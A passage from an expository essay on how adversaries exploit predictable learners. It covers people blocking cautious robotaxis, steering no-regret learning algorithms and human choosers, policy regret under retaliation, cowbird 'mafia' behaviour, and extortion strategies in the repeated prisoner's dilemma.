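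Millard-Ball's argument also requires pedestrians to know which cars drive themselves, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* points out. Suppose all cars look alike, but half have human drivers who fail to stop 1 time in 50 and the other half always stop. A pedestrian who steps out faces an average risk of 1 in 100, just high enough to keep them on the kerb. This protection is weak today because most robotaxis carry conspicuous sensors.

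He based his prediction on a model and had no data on how people behave around such cars. UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change* reports that he hadn't yet managed to step in front of one himself, because he always noticed them too late. He didn't think the result was all bad, because although passengers would have slow journeys, people on foot might get their streets back. Most of the pedestrians in his model are adversaries only in the narrow sense that they save time by making the car wait.

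### Blocked robotaxis

Waymo's driverless taxis, which run in several American cities, stop when they detect someone very close. Futurism's *Protesters Have Figured Out They Can Block Waymos and Berate Their Passengers* claims that the company's opponents have been keen to exploit this.

The main example is from San Francisco in January 2026. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026), which relays a New York Times article, describes a man who punched the windows of a Waymo for six minutes and screamed at the three passengers for "giving money to a robot". The passengers called Waymo's support staff, who told them to stay inside. Nobody could override the car. A crowd gathered, and some people cheered. The car drove off only when the man got distracted and stepped far enough away. The police later confirmed the details. One passenger, Doug Fulop, stopped using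 Waymo at night.

In another case, five people on e-bikes surrounded a Waymo in Los Angeles and tried to open its doors. Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026) quotes a press report in which police and company officials described a man who boxed the cars in and threw cartons of eggs at them. Barmann's *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (2026) reports that another passenger was left helpless while someone vandalized the car.

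These anecdotes show that some people hold robotaxis in place. They don't show how common this is, since newspapers have little reason to report uneventful rides. They also don't show whether people step in front of robotaxis more often than in front of other cars, as Millard-Ball's model predicts. Testing that prediction would require counting how often pedestrians step in front of each kind of car at the same crossings. Waymos can also get stuck in crowds when nobody is trying to stop them.

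The benefits of the cars' driving are better measured. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, notes that in Waymo's data, its cars are significantly less likely than human drivers to cause crashes with serious injuries. Waymo has an interest in that comparison, and a crash rate doesn't measure how much of the difference comes from stopping for people. Maxwell contrasts these data with a CNN investigation that found new problems, including disruption to emergency services and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

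It is also unclear how much obstruction has changed how the cars drive. SFist says Waymo's software has become a bit more aggressive and human-like over the years, though it is still very cautious near crosswalks. SFist gives no figures and doesn't suggest that people blocking the cars caused the change.

### Keeping the caution

Stopping can still be the better choice for a car even when people exploit its caution. Suppose hitting someone is 10,000 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily, and the car can't tell whether the person ahead is a prankster who would jump clear or a child who wouldn't. Even if only one in a thousand people would fail to get out of the way, driving on is, on average, ten times as bad as stopping.

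This calculation leaves out the extra pranksters that a policy of always stopping attracts. It should include them, for the same reason that policy regret counts the adversary's reactions. But even if the policy attracts so many that the car makes 500 pointless stops for every collision it prevents, the car loses 500 to avoid a loss of 10,000, so always stopping is still much better.

The car could try to deter pranksters with a mixed strategy, sometimes not stopping. Using the pedestrian's numbers from earlier, it would have to fail to stop more than once in 101 times, and some of the people it hit would be children or drunk people who had not considered the odds. Randomizing makes sense for the traveller choosing a road because neither choice is catastrophic.

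The choice is harder when stopping risks more than a short delay. A man who breaks a window may injure the passengers, and the car has to weigh that risk against the risk of a collision. SFist asks whether Fulop's car should have tried to get away even if it might have hit someone. But Anders Sorman-Nilsson, the passenger in the Los Angeles incident, felt safer than he would have with a human driver, who might have panicked and pressed him to hand over his phone or wallet. The car's cameras were also recording everything.

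A better approach is to make triggering the avoidance less rewarding, without changing the avoidance itself. Suppose the police catch a fraction d of the people who obstruct cars and impose a penalty F on each person caught. The pedestrian's expected gain becomes 1 − 101p − dF. If the car almost never fails to stop, the penalty deters once dF is above 1. If the police catch one offender in twenty, F has to outweigh the benefit of twenty crossings. The car's cameras could raise d. Penalties would probably work better on people in a hurry than on people in a rage, and in Fulop's case the police arrived only after the car had left.

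Penalties can also fall on the wrong people. Millard-Ball lists heavier enforcement against jaywalking, removing crosswalks and putting up fences as ways to keep traffic moving. All of these would inconvenience pedestrians who were not trying to obstruct anyone. He also suggests the opposite approach of giving busy streets to pedestrians and having cars drop passengers at the edge of the district. This would leave fewer cars to block, but passengers would have to walk farther.

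The car could also have more safe responses. Without breaking a rule against moving toward people, it could back away along a clear path, or a remote operator could choose one for it. One man could then no longer hold the car in place by standing in front of it, although five people on e-bikes might still be able to.

A robotaxi operator might have its cars learn to avoid streets where people often block them. That would spare some passengers a frightening ride, but it would also give the people who block cars more power. Now they can stop one car for as long as they stand in front of it, but then they could keep the operator's robotaxis off a whole street by blocking a few of them.

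## How can an adversary steer an agent whose learning rule it can predict?

An adversary steers a learning agent by giving it experiences chosen for how they will change its behavior. For example, people might block a few robotaxis so that the operator's other cars learn to avoid the street. Unlike triggered avoidance, steering creates a new response. An adversary can plan this only if it can predict how the agent will change after each experience, which is easy for many common learning algorithms.

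### Learners that go by the record

A *mean-based* learner adds up what each action would have earned in every round so far, and nearly always plays an action whose total is the highest or close to it. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) defines this precisely. In a game of T rounds, the learner plays an action with probability at most γ whenever that action's total is more than γT below another's, where γ is a small number that shrinks toward 0 as T grows. If T is 1,000 and γ is 0.05, an action more than 50 points behind another has at most a 5% chance of being played.

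Multiplicative Weights, a standard algorithm in online learning, works this way. It gives each action a weight

weight = exp(η × total so far)

and chooses among the actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. The learning rate η sets how much a lead counts. A related algorithm, EXP3, does much the same for learners that see only the payoff of the action they chose. Programmers like these algorithms because they have no regret, which means that their regret per round shrinks to nothing over a long game, whatever the opponent does.

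### A lesson that outlives the danger

Deng and colleagues constructed a small game in which a mean-based learner still does badly. In each round, the adversary chooses Top or Bottom and the learner chooses Left, Mid or Right. Each cell lists the adversary's payoff first and the learner's second. For Top and Left, 0.1 replaces the very small positive payoff in the original game.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
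|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The adversary's only good outcome, which earns it 2, is when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. But if it plays Bottom every time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the adversary loses 2.

A natural benchmark for the adversary is its *Stackelberg value*, the most it can get by committing to a strategy first and letting the learner best respond. Suppose the adversary publicly commits to playing Bottom with probability q. The learner can then expect 0.1 − 1.1q from Left, 2q − 1 from Mid and 0 from Right. It prefers Left if q is below 1/11, Right if q is between 1/11 and 1/2, and Mid if q is higher. The adversary gets 0 when the learner plays Left and −2 when it plays Mid. When the learner plays Right, the adversary gets 4q − 2, which is negative until q reaches 1/2, where the learner switches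 to Mid. The adversary's Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

The learner and the adversary now play 1,000 rounds. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the learner always plays the action with the best record and finds out after each round what all three actions would have earned. The adversary plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500.

| After round | Left's record | Mid's record | Right's record | Learner's next action |
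|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | – |

In the first half, the learner settles on Left, and Mid's record drops by 1 every round. When the adversary switches to Bottom, the learner stays on Left for another 50 rounds, until Left's lead is gone, and then moves to Right. Mid is now the best action, earning 1 a round, but its record starts from −500 and doesn't reach 0 until the game is over. The learner plays Right for the remaining 450 rounds, and the adversary gains about 900, or 0.9 a round, compared with a Stackelberg value of 0.

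The learner keeps avoiding Mid long after Mid has stopped being harmful, much as the rodents kept jumping after the shocks ended. Unlike the rodents, which couldn't tell that the shocks had stopped, the learner sees in every round that Mid would have yielded 1, but it weighs this evidence against 500 earlier bad rounds.

A real learning algorithm would do slightly better. Against Multiplicative Weights with η = 0.1, the same plan earns the adversary about 730 on average, mostly because the learner takes a while to settle on Left.

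The adversary doesn't need to know which mean-based algorithm it faces or observe what the learner does. It fixes all its moves in advance, so it counts as an oblivious adversary. It succeeds because it chose those moves with the learner's rule in mind.

The adversary does need to know roughly how long the game will last. If play continued after round 1,000, it could keep its 900 by alternating Top and Bottom, which earns it 0 on average. But repeating the trick would mean heavy losses. Left's record is now −450 and rises by only 0.1 for each round of Top, so getting the learner back to Left would take 4,500 rounds, at a loss of 2 each.

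The plan also relies on the learner's long memory. A learner that updated its estimates with a step size of 0.25, as in the first section, would return to Mid after three rounds of Bottom if it could see the payoff Mid would have given. But an adversary can also exploit a learner that forgets quickly, as happened to the fast relearner in the example with two routes.

### What regret misses

The learner in this game has no regret, which is the usual measure of a learner's performance. It earned 50 from Left in the first half, lost 50 when Left turned bad, and got 0 from Right, for a total of 0. Always playing Mid or always playing Right would also have earned 0, and always playing Left would have lost 450.

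*Swap regret* catches the mistake. It is how much the learner could have gained by replacing every use of one action with another, for each action separately. Let i_t be the learner's action in round t and r_t(i) what action i would have earned in that round. Then

swap regret = max_π Σ [r_t(π(i_t)) − r_t(i_t)]

where π is a replacement rule, such as "Mid instead of Right, and leave the rest alone". Applying this rule would have turned 450 rounds worth 0 into 450 rounds worth 1. No replacement for Left would have helped, so the learner's swap regret is 450. Ordinary regret is blind to this because it only considers playing Mid in all 1,000 rounds, including the 500 in which Mid was harmful.

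### When steering gains nothing

Deng and colleagues prove that an adversary facing any no-regret learner can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value per round, provided that none of the learner's actions is redundant. The adversary plays its Stackelberg mix every round, adjusted slightly so that the response it wants is strictly the learner's best. A learner that kept choosing something else would build up regret, so a no-regret learner soon switches to that response.

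This guarantee applies when the adversary faces a single learner. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives an example with two learners whose payoffs depend on each other. The learners cycle through three pairs of actions, and the adversary averages −1/3 a round. Its Stackelberg value is 0, even assuming the learners respond in the way that is worst for it.

The game and the learner determine whether the adversary can get more than the Stackelberg value by changing its behaviour over time. Deng and colleagues prove that any gain above that value becomes negligible in a long game if at least one of three conditions holds.

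An adversary gains nothing by steering a learner without regret if the game is constant-sum, meaning that one side's gain is always the other's loss. The two-route ambush is constant-sum because the ambusher wants the traveller to lose as much as possible. A traveller without regret does at least as well as someone who knew how often the ambusher would use each route and took the better route for the whole period. The ambusher could have got that result by announcing those frequencies at the start, so it gained nothing by changing position. The most it can get by announcing frequencies first, its Stackelberg value, is 7 a trip. The fast relearner lost 12 a trip, but it had large regret.

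An adversary can't average more than its Stackelberg value against a learner with no swap regret. In the rounds when the learner played Right, Right must have been close to the best response to the adversary's average behaviour in those rounds, since otherwise the learner would have done better by swapping it for another action. The adversary therefore earned no more in those rounds than it could have earned by committing to that average behaviour, which is at most its Stackelberg value. The same is true of the Left and Mid rounds, so the limit applies to its overall average. The argument fails for the learner in the example because the adversary played only Bottom in the 450 rounds when the learner played Right, and Right is not the best response to Bottom.

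Finally, the adversary can't do this if the learner has only two actions, because a learner with two actions and no regret has no swap regret either. Replacing every A with B means always playing B, and replacing every B with A means always playing A. Ordinary regret already makes both comparisons, and making both replacements at once gains the sum of the two. In the example, a learner without Left would play Right from the start, so the adversary would lose 1,000 in the first half and only win it back in the second. With Left available, the learner could play it without hurting the adversary while Mid's record got worse.

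Low swap regret is also the only complete protection in ordinary two-player games. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) proves that if an algorithm can end up with swap regret R, there is some game in which an adversary gets R/2 more than its Stackelberg value. In the game the proof constructs, the adversary's payoff is half of what the learner would gain from the best replacement rule, so the adversary benefits from exactly the mistakes the learner makes. A real adversary's interests may not match those mistakes as closely, so a learner with high swap regret can still be safe in a particular game.

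### Buyers and bidders

How much an adversary can gain by steering a learner depends on the game, as auctions show. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions* (Rubinstein and Zhao, 2024) studies two bidders who bid against each other repeatedly, one of them a mean-based learner. The rival can't get more than its Stackelberg value if it knows what the item is worth to the learner. But when that worth changes from round to round and only the learner knows it, the rival can get much more in some auctions.

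Game theorists call a game with this kind of private information Bayesian. A made-up example shows why private information helps the adversary. Each day an item is worth either 3 or 1 to a buyer, with equal chances, and the buyer must decide whether to buy it before learning the day's price. The seller's best fixed price is 3, at which the buyer buys on half the days and the seller earns 1,500 over 1,000 days. A price of 1 would sell every day but earn only 1,000.

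Instead, the seller gives the item away for 900 days and then charges 30 on each of the last 100. The mean-based buyer keeps one tally of what buying every day would have earned if the item had always been worth 3, and another for if it had always been worth 1. After the 900 free days, the first tally is 2,700. It then falls by 27 a day, so the buyer keeps buying until the end on days when the item is worth 3. The second tally is 900 and falls by 29 a day, so after 32 days of charging the buyer stops buying on days when the item is worth 1. On average, the seller earns 1,500 from the high-value days and 480 from the low-value days. The total of 1,980 is nearly everything the items were worth to the buyer over the 1,000 days.

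This seller exploits a good record, unlike the adversary in the Top-then-Bottom game, which exploited a bad one. The conclusion holds quite generally, although this example is extreme and a human shopper would surely notice a price of 30. Rubinstein and Zhao credit Braverman and colleagues with proving in 2018 that a seller can extract the full value of a mean-based buyer.

For each value of the item, the buyer has only two actions and almost no swap regret, which would protect it if the value never changed. Mansour and colleagues prove with an example of their own that running a separate low-swap-regret algorithm for each piece of private information isn't enough. The buyer's mistake is visible only in its whole plan, meaning what it does at each value. During the last 68 days, its plan was "buy if the item is worth 3, otherwise don't". Switching to "never buy" on just those days would have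 saved it 27 a day on half of them, or about 918 in total.

Mansour and colleagues therefore define *polytope swap regret*, which measures what the learner could have gained by replacing whole plans, and prove that an adversary can't get more than its Stackelberg value from a learner with no such regret. Rubinstein and Zhao prove the converse, as long as each piece of private information comes up reasonably often. But the running time of the algorithm that Mansour and colleagues propose grows with the number of plans, and a learner with three actions and ten possible values already has 3^10, or 59,049, of them.

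### How hard is it to find the best plan?

Top-then-Bottom is simple enough to work out by hand. In a larger game, the adversary has to plan a path through the learner's possible records. Each of the adversary's moves shifts the records by known amounts, and the highest record determines what the learner does next. Deng and colleagues show that finding the most profitable plan amounts to finding the best such path. With three actions, only two differences between records matter, so one could draw the path on paper. They left open how to find it in general.

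Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, prove that any efficient method of planning against a learner that uses Multiplicative Weights will in some games fall short of the best plan by an amount proportional to the number of rounds. The result holds unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. A method is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of rounds. The proof translates a version of the travelling salesman problem, in which all distances are 1 or 2, into a game, so that an efficient method that always found a nearly perfect plan could also be used to find a nearly perfect tour.

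This gives a learner some protection in a large, unfamiliar game, where the adversary can't count on finding the best way to steer it. But the protection is limited because the proof concerns the worst case and uses games in which the number of actions grows with the game's length. Assos and colleagues list efficient methods that others have found for auctions, contracts, deciding what information to reveal, games with two actions on each side, and learners with a short memory. These include many of the situations in which companies use learning algorithms.

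The result also concerns plans that are very close to the best. For the travelling salesman problem in question, mathematicians know only that it is hard to do better than 1,067/1,068 of the optimum, so the proof may guarantee only a tiny shortfall. An adversary needs a plan that earns more than its alternatives, not necessarily the best one, and in the three-action game the first idea one might try earns 900. A defender who wants to know its worst-case loss faces the same search as the adversary.

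Not knowing what each outcome is worth to the learner may hold the adversary back more than a lack of computing time. In all the examples so far, the adversary knew this. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an adversary that doesn't know it but gets advice, such as a predicted table of the learner's payoffs or a program that simulates the learner. Earlier work had shown that against some mean-based learners, an adversary without advice needs a number of rounds exponential in the number of its own actions to find a strategy that earns close to the Stackelberg value. In a large class of games, a good enough simulator reduces this to a polynomial number. The earlier work also showed that against a learner with no swap regret, a polynomial number is enough even without advice. Having no swap regret protects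 a learner from steering, but it can also make the learner's preferences quicker to discover.

Bad advice can turn the adversary's gain into a loss. In one example, both sides have two actions, and the adversary does best by playing its first action two-thirds of the time, for a gain of 0.33 a round. The adversary is advised to play it 70% of the time, which would reduce its gain by only 0.03 a round. If the advice had been 65%, the learner would have switched to its other action, and the adversary would have lost 3.5 a round.

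In a game this small, the adversary can check the advice by trying a mix somewhat above 70% and one somewhat below. If the learner responds differently to the two, the right mix lies in between. But Handina and colleagues prove that in some larger games, no method can guarantee both a payoff near the Stackelberg value when the advice is good and no regret when it is bad. Confirming the advice can also take about as many rounds as finding the strategy without it. A learner that keeps its preferences secret, or feeds the adversary false information about them, might benefit from these limits.

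They also simulated park rangers trying to steer poachers who hunted elephants. The rangers received predictions about what the poachers wanted, while the poachers learned from experience. The rangers' algorithm did better when the predictions were accurate and fell back on a safer strategy when they were wrong.

### Steering people

Nobody can write down people's learning rule the way they can write down Multiplicative Weights. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, therefore trained a neural network on records of people's choices until it could predict the next one. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second network, the adversary, to steer the first. This took hundreds of thousands of training steps, far too many to run with people. They then tested the trained adversary on new people recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk,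 a website for small paid tasks.

| Task | People behind the imitation | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | 484 | 157 | 70% of choices went to the adversary's target, compared with 50% for an even split |
| Pressing a key or holding back | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors per person, compared with 9.5 when the order was random |
| Investing with a selfish adversary | 232 | 209 | The adversary earned significantly more than a partner who repaid at random |
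| Investing with a fair-minded adversary | 232 | 155 | The two sides' earnings were significantly closer than with the random partner |

The first task is the closest to learned avoidance. People chose the left or right square 100 times, and after each choice saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task, so neither square was better. People still came to avoid one of them.

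In simulations against the imitation network, the adversary began by rewarding the target square repeatedly. Once the simulated person had settled on the target, the adversary assigned rewards to the other square when the person was unlikely to choose it, so those rewards went unseen. From then on it rewarded the target only occasionally, and saved the remaining target rewards for moments when the person strayed. Some simulated people tended to return to the target after an unrewarded try at the other square. The adversary exploited this by putting a reward on the other square right after they had left it.

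These people had the same problem as a program that stops choosing an action after a run of poor results and never updates its estimate of that action. They saw only the result of the square they chose, so the adversary could hide rewards on the other one. This adversary had more power than the one in the three-action game because it set the rewards directly instead of affecting them through its own moves.

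In the second task, people had to press the space bar when they saw one shape and hold back when they saw another. Of the 350 trials, 90% called for a press. The adversary could change only the order of the trials, and it couldn't see how people responded. It put more of the hold-back trials toward the end, when people tend to make more mistakes, but spread them out enough that people wouldn't stay on guard. The increase of 2.2 errors is small in absolute terms and probably has more to do with flagging attention than with learning.

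The third task was a ten-round investment game. In each round, a person received 20 units and chose how much to invest, the experimenters tripled that amount, and the adversary decided how much to repay. People generally invested more after a generous repayment. The selfish adversary repaid a lot in the early rounds, then sharply less, and nothing in the last. Like the seller who gave his goods away for 900 days, it built up a good record and then exploited it. Dezfouli and colleagues trained the fair version to show that the same method can be used for benign purposes.

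In the first and third tasks, the adversary steered people less successfully than it had steered the network. In the first task, 76.4% of the network's choices went to the target, compared with 70% of people's. One reason may be that the training data came from different groups of people. Another may be that the network had learned from people in ordinary conditions, while an adversary pushes people into unusual ones, where the network's predictions may be poor. The stakes were only a few cents, and people might be more careful with their savings.

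An adversary trained on one kind of learner also worked poorly against another. Dezfouli and colleagues trained a separate adversary against Q-learning, the algorithm that Ameloot tested, and 73.4% of Q-learning's choices went to its target. When the same adversary faced the network that imitated people, the figure fell to 58.1%. The adversary trained for people reached only 55.2% against Q-learning. Top-then-Bottom works on every mean-based learner because they all share one simple weakness, whereas the tactics that worked on people seem to have depended on finer details of how people choose.

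People also differ in how easily they are steered. *Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, analysed the same kinds of tasks, the two-way choice and the key press, using much smaller networks that are easier to interpret. It found that 36% of people resisted the steering, and that these people had been nearly indifferent between the options at the start. A measure of each person's habits before any steering predicted their susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60. The researchers suggest that auditors could fit such a network to the records of an app's users and look for preferences that have drifted outside the normal range. An adversary with the same records could use them to choose its targets.

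## What changes when the adversary punishes the avoidance?

An adversary can also punish avoidance. A gang that lives on protection money might burn down the shop of an owner who stops paying. *Retaliation* is harm that the adversary inflicts only because the learner avoided or refused something. Avoiding a small loss now leads to a larger one later, and a learner that judges each action by its immediate result will miss the connection.

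### Pay or refuse

Suppose an adversary demands a payment in every round. Paying costs the learner 0.2. Refusing costs nothing in that round but adds 0.8 to the learner's cost in the next round, whatever the learner does then.

| Cost this round | Paid last round | Refused last round |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0.8 |

Refusing loses 0.2 less than paying in both columns, so a learner that compares the two actions round by round learns to refuse. It then loses 0.8 a round, when it would have lost only 0.2 a round by always paying. A learner that sees only the loss from the action it took also learns to refuse. If it refuses at random in half the rounds, it loses 0.6 on average when it pays and 0.4 when it refuses, because the punishment for a refusal comes in the next round, whichever action it takes then.

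Ordinary regret is misleading for the same reason, because it holds the adversary's moves fixed.

| Over 1,000 rounds | Total cost | Regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Always refuse | 799.2 | 0 | 599.2 |

The adversary never punishes a learner that always pays. Refusing every time against those same moves would have cost nothing, so the learner has a regret of 200. A learner that always refuses has no regret, because paying against the same moves it faced would have added 0.2 to the cost of every round. Swap regret has the same problem, because replacing every "pay" with "refuse" seems to save 0.2 each time. A learner with no swap regret is safe from steering, but here it would refuse and be punished.

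The last column shows *policy regret*, which also counts the adversary's reactions. To define it exactly, *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* treats the cost of round t as a function f_t of everything the learner has done so far, x_1 to x_t. Then

policy regret = Σ f_t(x_1, …, x_t) − min_y Σ f_t(y, …, y)

where the second sum is what the learner would have lost by playing y from the start. In ordinary regret, the second sum contains f_t(x_1, …, x_{t−1}, y) instead, which keeps the learner's real past and changes only its present action.

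A learner can't keep both regret and policy regret low in this example. If it pays in n of the 1,000 rounds, its regret is 0.2n and its policy regret is about 0.6 × (1,000 − n). *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* proves that the same conflict can arise with adversaries that remember two or more rounds. Against some of them, every sequence of actions that keeps one kind of regret low makes the other grow in proportion to the length of the game.

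### An adversary that never forgives

No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive adversary. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove this with an adversary that responds only to the learner's first move. Any learning algorithm has some action y that it chooses in round 1 with probability p above zero. The adversary assigns a loss of 0 in round 1. In every later round, the loss is 1 if the learner started with y and 0 otherwise, regardless of what the learner does after round 1.

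Over T rounds, the learner's expected loss is p × (T − 1). It would have lost nothing by playing any action other than y throughout, so its policy regret is at least this large and grows in proportion to the length of the game. With two actions, the learner has at least a 50% chance of starting with one of them, so an adversary that picks this action as y can cause a policy regret of about 500 or more over 1,000 rounds. The learner's ordinary regret is 0, because all actions give the same loss after round 1.

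Better learning wouldn't help, because the learner discovers its mistake only when it is too late to correct it. The adversary in the proof is contrived, but a shop owner who refuses once and loses the shop is in much the same position.

An adversary can also defeat a particular algorithm without continuing to punish an earlier action. For example, it can run a copy of EXP3, one of the algorithms from the previous section, and set the loss for each action equal to the probability that EXP3 is about to choose it. Actions that EXP3 becomes more likely to choose then incur larger losses, so it ends up choosing evenly among its actions. With two actions, it loses about 0.5 per round throughout the game. A player who stuck to one action would lose less and less per round, because the adversary's copy of EXP3 would give that action an ever lower probability.

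### Holding an action for longer

The learner has better prospects if the adversary's memory is short. Suppose the cost of a round depends only on the present action and the *m* before it. The learner can then hold each action for a block of more than *m* rounds and judge it by its average cost over the block. In the pay-or-refuse example, *m* is 1, and ten-round blocks give these averages:

| Average cost per round in this block | Paid in the last block | Refused in the last block |
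|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Refuse | 0.72 | 0.80 |

Paying now costs 0.52 less than refusing in both columns, because nine of the ten punishments for refusing fall inside the block that caused them. Blocks of two rounds would be enough to make paying look better. A learner that knows *m* can also ignore the first *m* rounds of each block and see the true costs of 0.2 and 0.8.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that this method works with any algorithm that has low ordinary regret against adaptive adversaries. Let R(J) be the most regret the algorithm can have over J rounds, and let τ be the length of a block. Then

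policy regret ≤ τ × R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

The first term arises because the algorithm now makes only T/τ decisions, each of which counts τ times. The second covers the start of each block, when the adversary is still reacting to the previous action, and the third covers an unfinished block at the end. Longer blocks reduce the second term but increase the first. For EXP3, the best block length is proportional to the cube root of T, which gives a policy regret of order T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, leaving out constants, that is 10,000, compared with an ordinary regret of 1,000.

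*Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* proves that no algorithm can guarantee regret much lower than T^(2/3), even if the adversary remembers only one round and the learner sees the loss every action would have produced. In the proof, the loss in each round depends on how good the *previous* action was, and the adversary adds a penalty of 1 whenever the learner switches actions. The learner therefore finds out only about actions it has tried, and it is penalized for trying a different one.

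### Adversaries with more predictable reactions

These limits assume a worst-case adversary, and real opponents may react less strongly. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* considers two players who both use stable no-regret algorithms, such as Multiplicative Weights or EXP3. An algorithm is stable if changing the opponent's last few moves hardly alters what it does next. When two such players meet, low ordinary regret also gives them low policy regret. Ordinary regret doesn't account for how an opponent would react to a refusal, but this matters little when the opponent barely reacts.

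A blackmailer who punishes each refusal by 0.8 isn't stable, so the result doesn't protect against one. The result also accounts only for how the opponent would have reacted if the learner had changed its last few moves, so it could miss a reaction that built up slowly over the whole game.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* shows how a learner can work out the fixed rule by which an adversary reacts, even when the learner sees only part of what is happening. The learner keeps every model of the world and the adversary that fits the data reasonably well, and chooses the policy that would do best under the most favourable of these models. It plays this policy for *m* − 1 episodes without using the data, so that the adversary's memory fills with the new policy. It then collects data for up to 2 episodes the first time, 4 the next, then 8, and so on.

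The learner drops a policy early if the data contradict the model used to choose it. Without this check, it could stay with a bad policy for a fixed share of the game. With the check, its policy regret grows roughly as the square root of T, or about 1,000 over a million episodes, again ignoring constants. No algorithm can improve on this rate, even when the adversary does not react at all.

This is better than T^(2/3) because the learner knows more about the adversary. Its list of possible models must include the true one, and it must eventually be able to tell from its observations which model is right. The adversary's response must also change smoothly with the learner's policy. That excludes an adversary that tolerates a 9% refusal rate but retaliates in full at 10%, and many threats seem to work this way.

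### Cowbirds and warblers

Brown-headed cowbirds lay their eggs in other birds' nests and leave the hosts to raise the chicks. Most host species accept the eggs, even ones that look nothing like their own. In 1979 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that parasitic birds might enforce this acceptance by destroying the nests of hosts that reject their eggs. Biologists now call this the mafia hypothesis.

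Hoover and Robinson (2007), in *Retaliatory mafia behavior by a parasitic cowbird favors host acceptance*, tested whether cowbirds retaliate when their eggs are removed from the nests of prothonotary warblers in the forested wetlands of southern Illinois. The warblers' nest boxes stood on greased poles that kept the usual predators away, and in earlier years more than 95% of the nests had succeeded. But in 2002, when the researchers removed cowbird eggs from 50 nests for another study, only 60% succeeded.

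A follow-up experiment from 2003 to 2006 covered 182 nests, each with a different pair of warblers. An entrance 44 millimetres wide let in both species, while one 32 millimetres wide kept cowbirds out. Warblers don't reject cowbird eggs, so the researchers removed the eggs on the day the warblers began to incubate.

| Cowbird egg | Could cowbirds enter? | Nests | Share destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
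| Removed | Yes | 46 | 56% |
| None laid | Yes | 72 | 20% |
| Left in place | Yes | 32 | 6% |
| Removed | Not after the removal | 16 | 0% |
| None laid | Never | 16 | 0% |

Nests with open entrances produced 60% fewer young warblers when the researchers removed the cowbird egg than when they left it. Leaving the egg also harmed the warblers, but less than removing it did.

Human disturbance probably didn't cause the warblers to abandon or break their own eggs, because the researchers also removed eggs from the 16 nests that they then closed to cowbirds, and all of those survived. It is also hard to see why another animal of about the cowbird's size that could fit through the wide entrance would have spared nearly all the nests that still held a cowbird egg. It would also have had to spare 17 accessible nests that warblers started late in the season, after the cowbirds had stopped laying in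 warbler nests. Hoover and Robinson inferred from this pattern that cowbirds were responsible. They didn't see cowbirds destroy the eggs, though other researchers have filmed cowbirds doing so elsewhere.

It is less certain that the cowbirds were punishing anyone. They apparently also destroyed 20% of the nests where no cowbird had laid. Biologists call this farming, because it makes the hosts start again and gives the cowbird another chance to lay. It seems to work, since 85% of the 20 replacement nests that Hoover and Robinson could follow received cowbird eggs, compared with 36% of 81 other nests from the same period. A cowbird that destroys a nest after finding its egg missing might simply be farming too, though the warblers lose their eggs either way. The cowbird knows where that nest is because it has laid there, but it may never have found some of the others, which could explain part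 of the gap between 56% and 20%.

Other populations may not behave the same way. Turner, Hauber and Reichard (2022) studied dark-eyed juncos in Virginia in *Twenty-two years of brood parasitism data do not support the mafia hypothesis*. Researchers there had removed cowbird eggs from 116 nests and left them in 46. The nests without the egg did better, and only 5 of the 46 others produced any young juncos. A junco that accepts the egg therefore gains very little, so the threat of punishment gives it little reason to do so.

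The junco data are weaker evidence than the warbler experiment because nobody chose at random which eggs to remove. Rodents, the nests' main predators, could also reach them, and their attacks could have hidden a modest amount of retaliation. Turner and colleagues found signs of cowbird attacks in six nest records, but some of those nests had never lost a cowbird egg.

### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

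An adversary can retaliate without a separate act of punishment. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, a player can punish the other just by cooperating less. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can extort the other by forcing a fixed relationship between their average payoffs, whatever the other player does. Mutual defection gives each player 1. With an extortion factor of 3, the extorter's gain above that amount is three times the opponent's.

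The extorter needs to remember only the last round. Here is one strategy that works:

| Last round | Extorter's chance of cooperating now | Change since last round | Extorter's gain minus 3 × opponent's gain, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 22/26 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 13/26 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

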